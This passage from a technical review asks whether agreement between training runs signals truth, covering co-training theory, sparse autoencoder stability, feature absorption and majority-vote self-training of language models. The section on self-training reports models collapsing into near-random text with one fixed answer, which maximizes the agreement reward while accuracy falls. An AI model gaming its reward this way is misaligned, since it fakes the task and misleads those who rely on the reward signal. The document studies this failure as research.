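At r = 0, a disagreement rate of 2% implies an error rate of 1% (leaving aside solutions above 50%). At r = 0.9 the same disagreement rate implies an error rate of 11%, and at r = 0.95, 28%. At r = 1 the classifiers make identical mistakes and never disagree, whatever their error rate. Training can therefore reduce disagreement either by lowering the error rate e or by raising r, and we can't tell which has happened from the disagreement rate alone.

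Classifiers can also agree by ignoring their input. Two classifiers that always answer "not a course page" agree perfectly, and in Blum and Mitchell's data both would be wrong about the same 22% of pages. A useful guarantee must also exclude this case.

### When minimising disagreement is safe

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved such a guarantee for conditionally independent views. Take the examples that the second classifier assigns to some class, and let d be the share of them on which the first classifier disagrees. With enough unlabelled data, the first classifier's error rate on examples that truly belong to that class is at most about

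d / (1 − 2d)

A disagreement of 2% limits the error to about 2.1%, and a disagreement of 10% limits it to 12.5%. The bound requires that d be below one half for every class and that the second classifier predict every class often enough to estimate d. Constant classifiers fail the second condition. As in the simple case, the unlabelled data identify the classes but not their names, so a few labelled examples are needed to match names to classes. Classifiers may also abstain, but the bound then covers only the examples that the first classifier labels.

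This guarantee still holds after training for agreement because it covers all pairs of classifiers at once, including a pair that training chose for having the lowest disagreement. Within a class, nothing in one view predicts anything in the other, so exchanging labels can't make the classifiers' mistakes coincide more often than chance. Any agreement beyond chance must come from the class label. More complex classifiers need more data because they have more ways to agree by chance on a small sample.

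Real views are rarely independent, and Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, showed that a weaker condition is enough for co-training to succeed. They consider the positive examples that each classifier has confidently recognised so far, and require that

P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min(P(both are confident), P(neither is confident))

for some ε above zero. With ε = 0.5, for example, if both classifiers are confident about 20% of the positive examples and neither is confident about most of the rest, there must be at least another 10% on which only one of them is confident. Those are the examples from which the other classifier can learn. The condition must hold for any sets of examples about which the classifiers might be confident, so that the process never stalls.

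In one example, pages and links each fall into many clusters, and each page cluster is linked to only three link clusters. Knowing the page cluster therefore narrows the links to three clusters, so the views are far from independent. But a correct label can still spread from one page cluster to three link clusters, from those to more page clusters, and eventually to all the positive examples if the clusters are well connected.

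The weaker condition on the data requires a stronger one on the learning algorithm, which must never be confident but wrong. Balcan and colleagues also examined the case where the two views conflict on a small fraction of examples. In their approximate analysis, false labels are rare at first but spread in the same way as true ones. Accuracy rises while the classifiers still have many true positives to find, then falls as the number of false positives catches up. Accuracy also rose and then fell in their simulations, which used conflict rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

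Two studies of text classification tested what happens when the views are dependent or artificial. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (Nigam and Ghani, 2000), algorithms that used a natural, independent split of the words did better than algorithms that ignored it. Where no natural split existed, dividing the words artificially could still help. Co-training therefore sometimes works even when the theorems' conditions don't hold. Muslea (2001) created 60 text classification problems with controlled amounts of correlation and conflict between the views. The most reliable method had people label the most ambiguous examples, and it clearly outperformed four purely semi-supervised methods with no more labels than they used.

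Mutual learning, the other precursor that Marks and colleagues cite, trains several networks in parallel on the same inputs, without needing separate views, and uses a loss term that pulls their predictions together. These networks have outperformed networks of the same size trained to imitate a larger one. But in the standard form of mutual learning, each network also trains on the correct labels, which limits how far the networks can converge on a shared mistake. The results are good evidence that rewarding agreement can help models that have another reliable source of information. The theorems about independent views don't explain this success, and mutual learning provides no way to infer accuracy from agreement.

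### Two seeds have only one view

To apply these results to SAEs, one can treat each latent as a classifier that predicts whether the corresponding feature is present by firing or not firing on a token. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds have identical inputs, so their views are identical. Blum and Mitchell use identical views as their example of an "unhelpful" distribution, in which labels from one view may add no useful information about the other.

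The independence assumption fails completely here because, even when the label is known, one SAE's input fully determines the other's. The bound of Dasgupta and colleagues therefore doesn't cover MFR, however close MFR's penalty gets to zero. SAEs with different seeds make some different mistakes, so r is below 1 at the start of training. The penalty may then lower e, or it may only raise r.

Like the labels in mutual learning, the reconstruction loss rules out agreement as empty as that of the constant classifiers. It is a weaker constraint than the labels, though, because different dictionaries can have the same loss.

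Researchers could look for a real second view, and the most obvious candidates differ in what they leave shared.

| Possible second view | What would differ | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents | The sample of text | The network, the kind of text and the SAE design |
| Another layer, same token | The stage of processing | The input, much of the activation and the SAE design |
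| Another model, same text | The weights | The input, probably much of the training data, and the SAE design |
| Another passage from the same document | The words | The network, the author's style and the SAE design |

Co-training requires two views, meaning two sets of information about the same object. Training two SAEs on separate documents doesn't strictly provide this, because when researchers compare the SAEs on a common text, both receive the same activations. Splitting the documents guards against accidents of sampling, as subsampling does in stability selection, but it doesn't make the SAEs' other mistakes independent.

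Two layers give different activations for the same token, but the later activation still contains much of the earlier one, because each layer of a typical language model adds its output to the activation it receives. Activations from two different models don't have this direct link, but they still come from the same input, as they do when SAEs are trained across several models.

Two passages from one document may come closest to what co-training requires. Blum and Mitchell describe a similar case, in which David Yarowsky trained a program to tell whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. The program relied on the fact that "plant" probably has the same meaning throughout a document, even though the surrounding words vary. Similarly, a network could process two passages separately, and researchers could check whether a latent that fires on one has a counterpart that fires on the other.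 The passages would share a language and a topic but few exact phrases. This could work for features of whole documents, but not for features such as grammatical role, which change from word to word.

Even ideal views of this kind share only a property of the text, so their agreement could show that a latent tracks that property accurately, but not that the network uses it.

### Language models that train on their own majority answer

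Recent work on language models has tested rewarded agreement with a single view on a large scale. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaces that answer with a vote. The model generates 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing their correct answers.

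The gains were large. The table shows the percentage of correct responses on three sets of math problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

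The improvement depended on what the model already knew. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest.

They explain the success on hard problems partly by "lucky hits". On AIME 2024 the majority answer was initially correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that, even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received a 0. But 92% is only about five points better than giving every response a 0, because the model answered only about 13% of these questions correctly before training. And whenever the majority answer is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong response.

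#### Why accuracy can rise above the first vote

If a model gives one wrong answer to a question half the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer will usually win the majority vote and be rewarded. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on that question then drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. On this account, training can at best make each response as accurate as the original majority vote.

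Models have exceeded that limit. After TTRL, a small Qwen model's responses on AMC were, on average, more than 20 points more accurate than its original majority vote among 16 responses. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to how training combines questions. Each training step adds up the weight changes from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to the same set of weights. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76. They estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong label.

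Training for agreement improves accuracy only if the errors push the model in different directions. The sum of 256 changes of length 1 has a length of about 16 if their directions are random, but 256 if they all have the same direction. Correct labels tend to push the model in a common direction, so their combined effect grows faster than that of scattered errors.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the correct rewards in two ways. They measured the cosine similarity between the resulting expected update and the update from uncorrupted rewards, where 1 means no change in direction. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the similarity at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed partly away from the correct one. Majority-vote rewards gave a similarity of about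 1, because the model's wrong answers were mostly specific to individual questions. The effect of errors therefore depends less on their number than on whether they have something in common, as with shared errors between SAEs.

Training with correct labels still produced a better model. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-response vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would. They expect majority rewards to do worst in areas with widespread misconceptions, where a model makes the same mistake on many questions.

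#### How models settle on confident wrong answers

With longer training, accuracy can improve and then collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on other problems. Peak accuracy was about double the original model's in all three cases. With two of the sets, this matched training with correct answers. The third and hardest set, DAPO, has about 17,000 problems. With it, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then fell sharply.

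As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Every response then matched the majority and earned the full reward, just as two classifiers that always answer "not a course page" always agree. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question maximizes the reward.

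Test-time training may have avoided this because its datasets are so small. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer for nearly every question, though the answers differed between questions. All the responses to a question then received the same reward, so training stopped changing the model before it learned to give the same answer to every question. With a larger dataset, the model still answers some questions inconsistently, so training keeps pushing it towards consistency.

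It is less clear how well majority rewards work beyond a few families of models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and science. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training improved under majority rewards, though a general Qwen model gained on science for a while before collapsing towards a single output after 500 steps. Zuo and colleagues had found gains for Llama models too, but they tested the models on the same questions they had trained them on, while Rahman and colleagues used held-out questions and trained for longer. The two results are compatible if majority rewards help a model settle on its best answer to questions it has trained on but don't always improve its answers to new ones.

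### Which remedies worked

One remedy is to stop the model from influencing its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question, stored the majority answers, and trained against those. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as with votes retaken during training. The model could no longer get a high reward by giving every question the same answer, because the stored labels differed from question to question. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, however, fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the improvement that correct labels would have brought.

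Training on easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the one-third of DAPO problems on which the model's responses agreed most, which they could select without knowing the correct answers. The model kept improving through three passes over the data and became about as accurate as a model trained with correct answers on the whole set. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly rewards a majority answer only if it meets strict criteria, and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. Both approaches assume that answers with strong agreement tend to be correct, so neither protects against a mistake that the model makes consistently.

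Taking more votes doesn't help when the model prefers the wrong answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error for questions with two possible answers: chance, because a limited sample of responses may not reflect the model's true preference, and bias, because that preference may itself be wrong. If the model answers correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote among 5 responses is wrong about 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. They developed a method that learns more cautiously from questions with divided votes, and it matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it reduces only the error due to chance. Bias generally can't be detected without outside information, because a model that is consistently wrong agrees with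 itself as much as one that is consistently right.

The other successful remedies all use such information. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to stop training near peak accuracy, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before repeated rewards increase its share of the vote.

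Rahman and colleagues added the information before reinforcement learning began. They first trained a small Llama model, which had not improved with majority rewards, on solutions that included the full reasoning and ended in correct answers. Majority rewards then improved its performance on new problems, and did so more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect.

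## Are agreed features true where the truth is known?

The recurrence rates in the worked examples so far were assumptions, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. With synthetic data, researchers write the list themselves before they train any SAEs. They can then check whether the features that runs agree on are on it.

### How to build activations from known features

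Researchers first draw random directions to serve as the true features. For each synthetic activation, they choose a few features to be active, give each one a random strength, and add up the results:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_G f_G

Here G is the number of features, f₁ to f_G are their directions, and a₁ to a_G are their strengths, most of which are zero. The SAE receives only x. After training, the researchers compare its dictionary with the true directions.

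Marks and colleagues drew 512 features in 256 dimensions, so the features had to overlap, as they do in superposition. They divided the features into 12 groups to make them correlated, and gave each active feature a strength between 0 and 1. Their SAEs had 512 latents, one for each true feature. They set k to 36, which they give as the exact number of active features in each vector. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how many are active in each of its vectors.

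The k of 36 may not have been correct. It would be right if every vector took three features from each of the 12 groups. But in the procedure that Marks and colleagues describe, each vector takes three features from a single group, so only three would be active. If the data followed that description, k was 12 times too large, and too large a k can itself make an SAE learn false features.

### Latents that agreed but were false

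Marks and colleagues began with two ordinary SAEs, trained without any reward for agreeing. For each latent, they measured its similarity to its one-to-one match in the other SAE and to its match among the true features. The two similarities had a correlation of 0.625. Features that recurred tended to be closer to the truth, but agreement accounted for only about 39% of the variation in similarity to the true features (0.625 squared). The correlation also doesn't provide the two recurrence rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

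One cluster of latents matched closely across the two SAEs but matched no true feature, which weakened the correlation. Marks and colleagues found that the cluster had about 15 latents per SAE, or 3% of the dictionary, in some runs and about 5 in the others, with no sizes in between. Those in the cluster were significantly less likely to fire than the rest of the latents.

These latents are a clear example of a shared error. They are also surprising, since dead latents rarely have a match in another run. Marks and colleagues attribute the size of the cluster to the starting weights, but don't explain why its latents match. They may match because early training pulls many latents towards the average of the data, which is the same for every run, before some of them stop firing. That average isn't zero, because all the strengths are positive, and it doesn't resemble any single feature. A researcher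 could have found most of these latents by checking how often each one fires, whereas selecting features for agreement would have kept them.

Restarting the SAEs that had too many inactive latents reduced the cluster to the smaller size and raised the correlation to 0.668. Training did not yet reward agreement between runs, so the restarts alone account for this improvement.

Marks and colleagues then added the agreement penalty to complete their method, MFR. The cluster disappeared, though it isn't obvious why, since the penalty puts little pressure on latents that already match. They also report that the MFR dictionaries recovered more of the true features, but show the size of the gain only in a graph. The penalty changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%. They don't give the correlation between agreement and truth for the SAEs trained with the penalty, which would show whether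 agreement still indicates truth when training rewards it.

### Why true features can fail to recur

Song and colleagues trained SAEs independently and compared the similarity between runs (PW-MCC) with the similarity to the truth (GT-MCC). In their simplest test, which used TopK SAEs with the correct number of latents and the correct k, the two scores rose together during training and ended near 0.97. They then tested SAEs with too many or too few latents.

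| Dictionary size | True features | Latents | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the dictionary is too large, a run can use several latents for slightly different versions of one true feature, and another run will learn different versions. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. Part of the gap between GT-MCC and PW-MCC also comes from how they are averaged. GT-MCC averages the best 80 matches and leaves out the other 80 latents, while PW-MCC averages all 160. If the better half matched across runs at 0.95 and the other half at 0.59, PW-MCC would be 0.77.

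When the dictionary is too small to hold all the features and they are equally common, the loss doesn't determine which ones a run should learn. If each run learned a random 80 of the 800 features perfectly, its GT-MCC would be 1, but two runs would have only about eight features in common.

The actual SAEs did much worse than that. The appendix gives nearly the same scores for a test with these sizes and only 20 activation dimensions. By a rough calculation, 80 random directions in 20 dimensions would score about 0.65 against the 800 true features and about 0.5 against another random 80, so scores of 0.75 and 0.60 are not far above chance. In the matched test, which had eight dimensions, the standard L1 SAE scored 0.63, about what random directions would score.

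Even two runs that learn the same feature are usually less similar to each other than to the truth. If both latents have a cosine similarity of c with the true direction, then

similarity between runs = c² + (1 − c²)r

where r is the cosine similarity between their errors, meaning the parts of the two latents at right angles to the true direction. If c is 0.9 and the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the similarity between runs is 0.81. This helps explain why PW-MCC never rose clearly above GT-MCC in these tests, and why Song and colleagues treat it as a practical lower bound on closeness to the truth. But if both runs make the same error, r is 1 and their similarity is 1, however far they are from the truth.

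Recurrence also depends on how common a feature is. Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups, whose frequencies varied much as word frequencies do in text, and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents that a group received rose roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. The SAEs also recovered the features of common groups more accurately. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average loss.

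In a larger simulation with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, latents that fired more often had closer matches in other runs. This trend was weak with 80 or 160 latents and strong with 10,000. Song and colleagues attribute it to common features getting enough latents, or more than enough, to be learned stably. But they also found that an excess of latents lowers agreement, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

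A feature that doesn't recur may therefore be true but rare, or it may be one of many true features that didn't all fit in a small dictionary. It may also belong to a true group of features that runs recover only as a region, as in the synthetic model of Gerasimov and colleagues.

### The uniqueness theorem

Song and colleagues also support their case for PW-MCC with a theorem from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* The theorem guarantees that only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its columns, under three conditions:

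- **Exact sparsity.** Every data point is a sum of at most k columns of the true dictionary, and the learned dictionary rebuilds every point exactly from at most k of its own columns.
- **The spark condition.** Two different combinations of at most k true columns never produce the same point. This is equivalent to requiring that no set of 2k or fewer columns is linearly dependent.
- **Enough data.** The data contain sufficiently many points from each possible combination of k features.

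The case of k = 1 shows why this works. Each data point is then a multiple of one true column and must also be a multiple of one learned column, so the two columns point in the same direction. Two true columns can't match the same learned column, because they would then be parallel, and the spark condition rules that out. The learned columns are therefore the true ones in some order.

With k = 2, the points that combine features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and those that combine features 1 and 3 fill another. A dictionary that rebuilds all the points from two columns at a time must reproduce both planes. The planes meet in a single line along the direction of feature 1. The general proof uses the same idea in higher dimensions.

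The amount of data that guarantees uniqueness grows very quickly with the number of features and the number active at once. Song and colleagues' matched test had 16 features with three active at a time, or 560 possible combinations. One version of the theorem, for randomly drawn data, implies that their 50,000 points were enough with about 95% probability. Their TopK SAE for Pythia-160M had 16,384 latents and a k of 20, which allows nearly 10⁶⁶ combinations. The theorem would require at least one data point from each, but they trained on only 500 million tokens. Hillar and Sommer don't prove that so much data is necessary, but their guarantee doesn't extend to SAEs of this size.

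Song and colleagues apply the theorem to two SAEs instead of an SAE and the true features. If both SAEs meet the conditions on the same data, their dictionaries must match. They prove that a TopK SAE satisfies the spark condition if it reconstructs perfectly and if every possible sparse set of activations occurs in training. No finite dataset can meet the second requirement, because the activations can take infinitely many values, so Song and colleagues use varied data to approximate it.

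As Song and colleagues point out, this guarantee of agreement doesn't require ground truth. It guarantees truth only if a true dictionary exists and meets the conditions. In that case, a single run with perfect reconstruction would already have found it, so a second run would add nothing. If the conditions fail, the theorem doesn't connect agreement with truth, and the runs may agree for some other reason.

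### Feature absorption

The objective itself can favour false features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where one feature always accompanies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both facts will activate "starts with S" whenever it activates "short". An SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leaving its "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. The "short" latent has then absorbed the more general feature.

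They reproduced this with four features at right angles and an L1 SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs, and each of the others on 5%. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of the two directions.

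The L1 penalty explains why. Feature 0 now appears alone on 20% of inputs and together with feature 1 on 5%. With the true dictionary, the two latents' activations add up to 1 on inputs with feature 0 alone and to 2 on inputs with both, for an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. With absorption, one latent firing at strength 1 is enough in both situations, so the average falls to 0.25. If the SAE keeps its columns at length 1, the absorbing latent has to fire at about 1.41, which raises the average to 0.27. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so the false one has the lower loss because its L1 penalty is smaller.

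Chanin and colleagues didn't match features between seeds, but their proof that absorption lowers the loss doesn't depend on the seed, so separate runs on these data should make the same mistake. Two such runs would have a PW-MCC of 1, and each would have a GT-MCC of 0.93. The absorbing latent is at 45 degrees to feature 1, so their similarity is 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. The latent for feature 0 points in exactly the right direction but misses a fifth of the inputs that contain the feature, and comparing directions can't detect this error. Rewarding agreement wouldn't correct these errors, because the runs would already agree.

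The same thing happens in language models. In one Gemma-2-2B SAE, a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" didn't fire on "short", but a second latent did. The second latent was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the second latent, removing the rest had no significant effect.

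Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested. Hundreds of these came from Gemma Scope and shared a seed, so they aren't evidence that the error survives a change of seed. But absorption also appeared in SAEs they trained themselves on Qwen and Llama models, including TopK SAEs. These have no L1 penalty to encourage absorption, but absorption still frees one of the k places for another latent. It is less clear that different runs would learn the same absorbed features. "Starts with S" covers thousands of words, and each run may absorb it into the latents for different words.

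### Errors from the wrong sparsity level

Training also favors false features if too few of an SAE's latents can fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example with two features at right angles. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE can activate only one latent per input. With the true dictionary, its error is 0 when the first feature is alone and 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards the second feature lowers the average to 0.154. The SAE could reach zero by using its second latent for the sum of the two features, as in absorption.

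The effect persisted in a test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE that allowed only five active latents, and its reconstruction error was 2.73. An SAE they built from the true features, with the same limit, had a higher error of 4.88. Allowing 18 active latents also produced mixtures, but many of the other latents were correct.

They prove that, for features at right angles and a simple TopK SAE, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss when k is too small, so some slight change to it always reduces the error. In a test with two active features on average, they started an SAE at the true dictionary but allowed only 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away. Each latent gained a positive component of features that were positively correlated with its own, and a negative component of those that were negatively correlated.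 When the features were uncorrelated, no mixing occurred.

So every run will be wrong if k is too small, but the runs may not all be wrong in the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained some of their SAEs with five seeds but didn't match the features between them. Since the mixing follows correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, the false features probably recur in simple cases like these. Calculating PW-MCC for the same SAEs would show whether they do.

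Song and colleagues considered the possibility in an appendix. They generated data with eight active features out of 40 and tried values of k from 2 to 16. GT-MCC was highest at k = 8. It fell sharply when k was too small and more gradually when k was too large, so they recommend choosing a k that is slightly too high rather than too low. They also warn that a high PW-MCC combined with poor reconstruction may indicate "consistent but incomplete feature recovery". But they report only GT-MCC for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the SAEs with a low k agreed with one another.

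The experiment was also poorly suited to finding the true features, because the activations had only eight dimensions. Almost any eight dictionary columns can exactly reconstruct any point in an eight-dimensional space, so the spark condition fails and perfect reconstruction at k = 8 can't distinguish the true dictionary from others.

Whether false features recur at a low k matters because Song and colleagues recommend using PW-MCC to choose k. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they tried six values between 20 and 640, and 80 gave the highest PW-MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right value for this layer is between 200 and 250. Their estimate isn't ground truth, because it is based on how much an SAE's decoder directions overlap and how well its latents work as classifiers. The two papers also used slightly different kinds of SAE. But if the estimate is roughly correct, choosing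 the k with the most agreement selects an SAE that mixes features.

### What success on synthetic data leaves open

Song and colleagues' matched test couldn't have revealed absorption, because no feature depended on another. It also couldn't have revealed the errors that come from a wrong k, because they had set k correctly. A test that leaves out these causes of shared errors will make agreement look like a better guide to truth than it may be in a language model.

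Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a more demanding test in *SynthSAEBench*. Their synthetic data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The features fire at unequal rates and in correlated ways, and 10,880 of them belong to trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does. No type of SAE they tried recovered the features perfectly.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that reconstruction can be good even when the features are mostly wrong. One SAE explained 80% of the variance in the data, but the mean similarity between true and learned features was only 0.32. The best TopK SAE explained 95%, with a similarity of 0.83. "Matryoshka" SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, recovered the features best in *SynthSAEBench* and worst in *Sanity Checks*, perhaps because the studies used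 different training settings and similarity scores.

Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they use to judge SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark and added controls, including SAEs with random weights and one built from the true features. Chanin concluded from this and other checks that researchers should stop using two standard scores. Researchers could test PW-MCC the same way, on data where absorption and mixing can occur.

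Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test". Its activations are sums of fixed directions, which is what SAEs assume, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence that a method will work, because a real model may not satisfy that assumption. For example, some concepts in language models form circles, so an SAE has no single direction to find. Runs might still agree on how to divide a circle into directions, and testing on data made only from fixed directions would not reveal that mistake.

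Synthetic vectors also don't come from a network that performs a task, so they can show whether a feature helped generate the data, but not whether a network would use it.

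## Can runs agree without converging?

Two runs may finish with matching dictionaries because the data made them converge, or because they started with the same dictionary and training never moved them far apart. A similarity score calculated after training doesn't show which happened. The best-documented example is the archetypal SAE, which scores far higher on stability than ordinary SAEs. Its critics attribute the gain to a shared starting point.

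### Directions built from data points

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed the design for vision models. They suspected that ordinary SAEs differ between runs because training can leave a direction almost anywhere, including far from any real activation. Each update combines a term that pulls the dictionary towards the activations with a second term that depends on the current dictionary, and therefore on the random starting weights. If the second term dominates, runs with different seeds can learn different directions.

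Their remedy is to build every direction out of activations. In the strictest version, each direction is a weighted average of data points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. That isn't practical with more than 100 million activations, so Fel and colleagues first run k-means and use its centres, or centroids, in place of the full data. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

Each row of C is a centroid, each row of W holds the weights for one direction, and each row of D is the resulting direction. Λ is a correction that lets a direction move slightly away from the weighted average, and δ limits the length of that correction. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

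For example, suppose the centroids are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), and one row of W is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The weighted average is (3, 2). Any such average lies within the triangle formed by the three centroids, their "convex hull". If the matching row of Λ is (0, −0.5), adding it gives a final direction of (3, 1.5). This correction matters because k-means centroids lie inside the cloud of data, so averages of them can't reach its edges.

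The main stability test used dictionaries of 2,000 directions for DINOv2. Fel and colleagues trained each kind of SAE four times and compared the runs with a score that is essentially the PW-MCC. TopK SAEs scored 0.542, while archetypal SAEs with the correction scored 0.927. The archetypal SAEs explained 89.3% of the variance and the TopK SAEs 89.5%, so the gain in stability seemed to cost almost nothing. (The TopK baseline varies a lot with the settings. Nelson and colleagues measured 0.836 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2.)

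Fel and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. If both runs use the same data A, have m directions each and leave out Λ, the limit is

‖D − D′‖ ≤ 2√m · ‖A‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is too weak to explain the result. An average of data points can't be longer than the longest data point, and two vectors of length at most L can't be more than 2L apart. The limit therefore follows from the lengths alone, and two dictionaries with nothing in common would satisfy it.

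### A distance of zero before training

The published pseudocode starts W as the identity matrix and Λ at zero, so each direction starts out equal to the centroid with the same index. Runs that use the same centroids therefore start with the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that the distance between such runs is zero before training begins.

The archetypal runs differed in the order of their data and in the random weights of their encoders, but these differences could affect the dictionary only through training. The ordinary SAEs had no common starting dictionary. The runs behind the 0.542 and 0.927 figures therefore differed both in the constraint on the directions and in whether they shared a starting dictionary.

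Brzozowski and Chung use this case to separate stability from stabilization. Runs are stable if their dictionaries match at the end. They stabilize if they start with different dictionaries and move towards the same one during training. A shared start can produce stability without any stabilization, much as a shared seed may have produced the matching features in Gemma Scope. (Tied initialization, which the weight-regularized SAEs use, is a different matter, because it doesn't connect separate runs.)

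If runs share a starting point and training hardly moves a direction from it, the direction will recur in every run whether it is real or an artefact. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the recurrence is little evidence that the direction is real. Latents that never fire ("dead" latents) are the extreme case, because they match perfectly across runs with a shared start. Few latents were dead in the archetypal SAEs that Fel and colleagues trained, so dead latents contributed little to the 0.927.

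Comparing runs that share a start can still be informative. If training moves the directions a long way and the runs still agree, the order of the data evidently doesn't matter much. But neither paper reports how far the directions moved from their centroids, so a high final score could mean either that training brought the runs to the same directions or that it barely changed the ones they started with.

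### Separating the start from the constraint

To find out which change produced the stability, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same centroid start. They worked from a notebook released by Fel and colleagues that trains small SAEs on DINOv2 activations from one image class, rabbits. They then repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M with text from Wikipedia. Both times, they trained for 20 passes over the data. The distances below are 1 minus the average similarity after one-to-one matching, so a lower distance means more stability. R² is the share of variance explained.

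| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centroid start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared centroid start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone made the ordinary SAE more stable than the archetypal one on both models. Adding the archetypal constraint to that start raised the distance from 0.068 to 0.243 on DINOv2 and from 0.112 to 0.170 on Pythia. The constraint also made reconstruction worse, particularly on Pythia, whereas Fel and colleagues had reported near-equal figures for DINOv2.

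Brzozowski and Chung also tested the archetypal SAE with its constraint switched off, and it gave exactly the same distances as the ordinary SAE with the centroid start. They explain that this had to happen, because without the constraint the two are the same model in different code. The result confirms that the code works as intended but isn't a second piece of evidence.

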